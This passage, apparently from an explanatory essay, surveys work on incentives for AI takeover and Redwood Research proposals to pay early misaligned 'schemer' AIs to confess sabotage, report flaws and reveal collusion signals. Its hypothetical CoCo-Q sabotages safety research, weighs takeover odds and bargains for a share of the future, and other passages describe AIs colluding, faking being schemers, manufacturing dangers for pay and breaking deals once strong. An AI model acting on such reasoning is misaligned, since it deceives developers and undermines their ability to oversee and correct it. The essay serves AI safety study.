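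Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If they know that the AI would gain from a takeover, or at least lose nothing, they prefer to shut it down first. The AI expects this, so there is no stable peace. If the AI would lose by attacking, both sides can cooperate. This analysis assumes one AI facing a united humanity. For several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that a single system with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the rest. That is plausible, but the others might also unite to stop it, as rivals often do against a leader.

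### Paying misaligned AIs to cooperate

A deal is easier to reach with an AI that cannot take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such systems to reveal that they are misaligned. A schemer is an AI that works against its developers while pretending to cooperate.

The proposal opens with a story set in 2028. A company uses a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q, which is too weak to take over but sabotages safety research. Nobody notices, and the company builds a stronger misaligned AI, CoCo-R, which leads to an AI takeover. In the version Redwood Research hopes for, CoCo-Q accepts a payment to stop its sabotage, show how it has deceived its developers, report security flaws and reveal any signals AIs could use to collude.

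CoCo-Q might accept because its other options are poor. The company will soon replace it, and a stronger successor may not share its goals or reward it for its help. Suppose CoCo-Q has a 1 percent chance of controlling the future, values each share of the future in proportion to its size, and sees a 60 percent chance that humans will stay in control and keep their side of the deal. An offer of 2 percent of the future is then worth 1.2 percent to it, so it accepts. An AI with a 30 percent chance of taking over would want at least half the future on the same terms. An AI with modest wishes, such as more computing time or better treatment of animals, would be much easier to satisfy.

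Humans also have an advantage over later AIs in competing for CoCo-Q's help, because humans already exist and can make it an open offer, while CoCo-Q would have to guess what a future AI might give it in return. This gives humans a chance to break up an alliance before all its members exist.

They might use the same method against a conspiracy of several AIs. If each of ten conspirators independently had a 10 percent chance of accepting an offer to inform on the others, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one accepted. But if all ten were copies of the same model, they would probably all accept or all refuse.

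### Revealing, trusting and keeping a promise

An AI that admits to being misaligned gives up its main protection, because its developers could use the confession to retrain it and refuse to pay. The developers would also remember the negotiation, which the AI would forget by default. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies regularly ask their AIs about deals and promise to compensate any AI that reveals its misalignment. Another idea is to have a representative of each side negotiate on a sealed computer, then publish only the result and erase both representatives' memories. If the talks fail, neither side learns the other's secrets, but a published deal may still reveal something about how strong each side thought it was.

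The AI also has good reasons to doubt the offer. Developers test models with invented situations and can train them to believe false facts, so an offer of payment may look like another test. Even a sincere company may later find the payment inconvenient, and an AI has no legal standing to sue. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees hold money for the AI and represent its interests. This would help only if the AI trusted the trustees more than the company. Companies could also build a record of paying for small favours and adopt a public rule against using fake offers as traps.

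Some deals need much less trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon over those that depend on long-term human promises. For example, a company could immediately pay an AI for reporting a security flaw that the company's engineers can confirm. It could not check as quickly whether the AI had kept a promise to stop sabotaging safety research, though that promise may be more valuable.

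Such offers could reward the wrong behaviour. A model that has read about the payments might claim to be a schemer when it isn't, and an AI might create a danger to be paid for removing it. Redwood Research suggests paying only AIs that are actually scheming and can help. But that is difficult to judge at the time, so people might have to withhold much of the money until they have better tools for examining what the AI was doing.

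Delaying the AI's share also gives it a reason to keep its word, since it receives that share only if humans remain in control. That reason weakens as the AI gets stronger. An AI that expected 2 percent of the future from the deal might break it once it had a good chance of taking 50 percent. To hold the AI to the deal, humans would need to keep its chance of a takeover low or have another AI power willing to defend the agreement.

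With early AIs, the more immediate difficulty is that the company replaces them. CoCo-Q might keep its promise, but its successor, CoCo-R, has promised nothing, has its own goals and is strong enough to ask for much more. The deal with CoCo-Q would help mainly if people used its information before they built CoCo-R.
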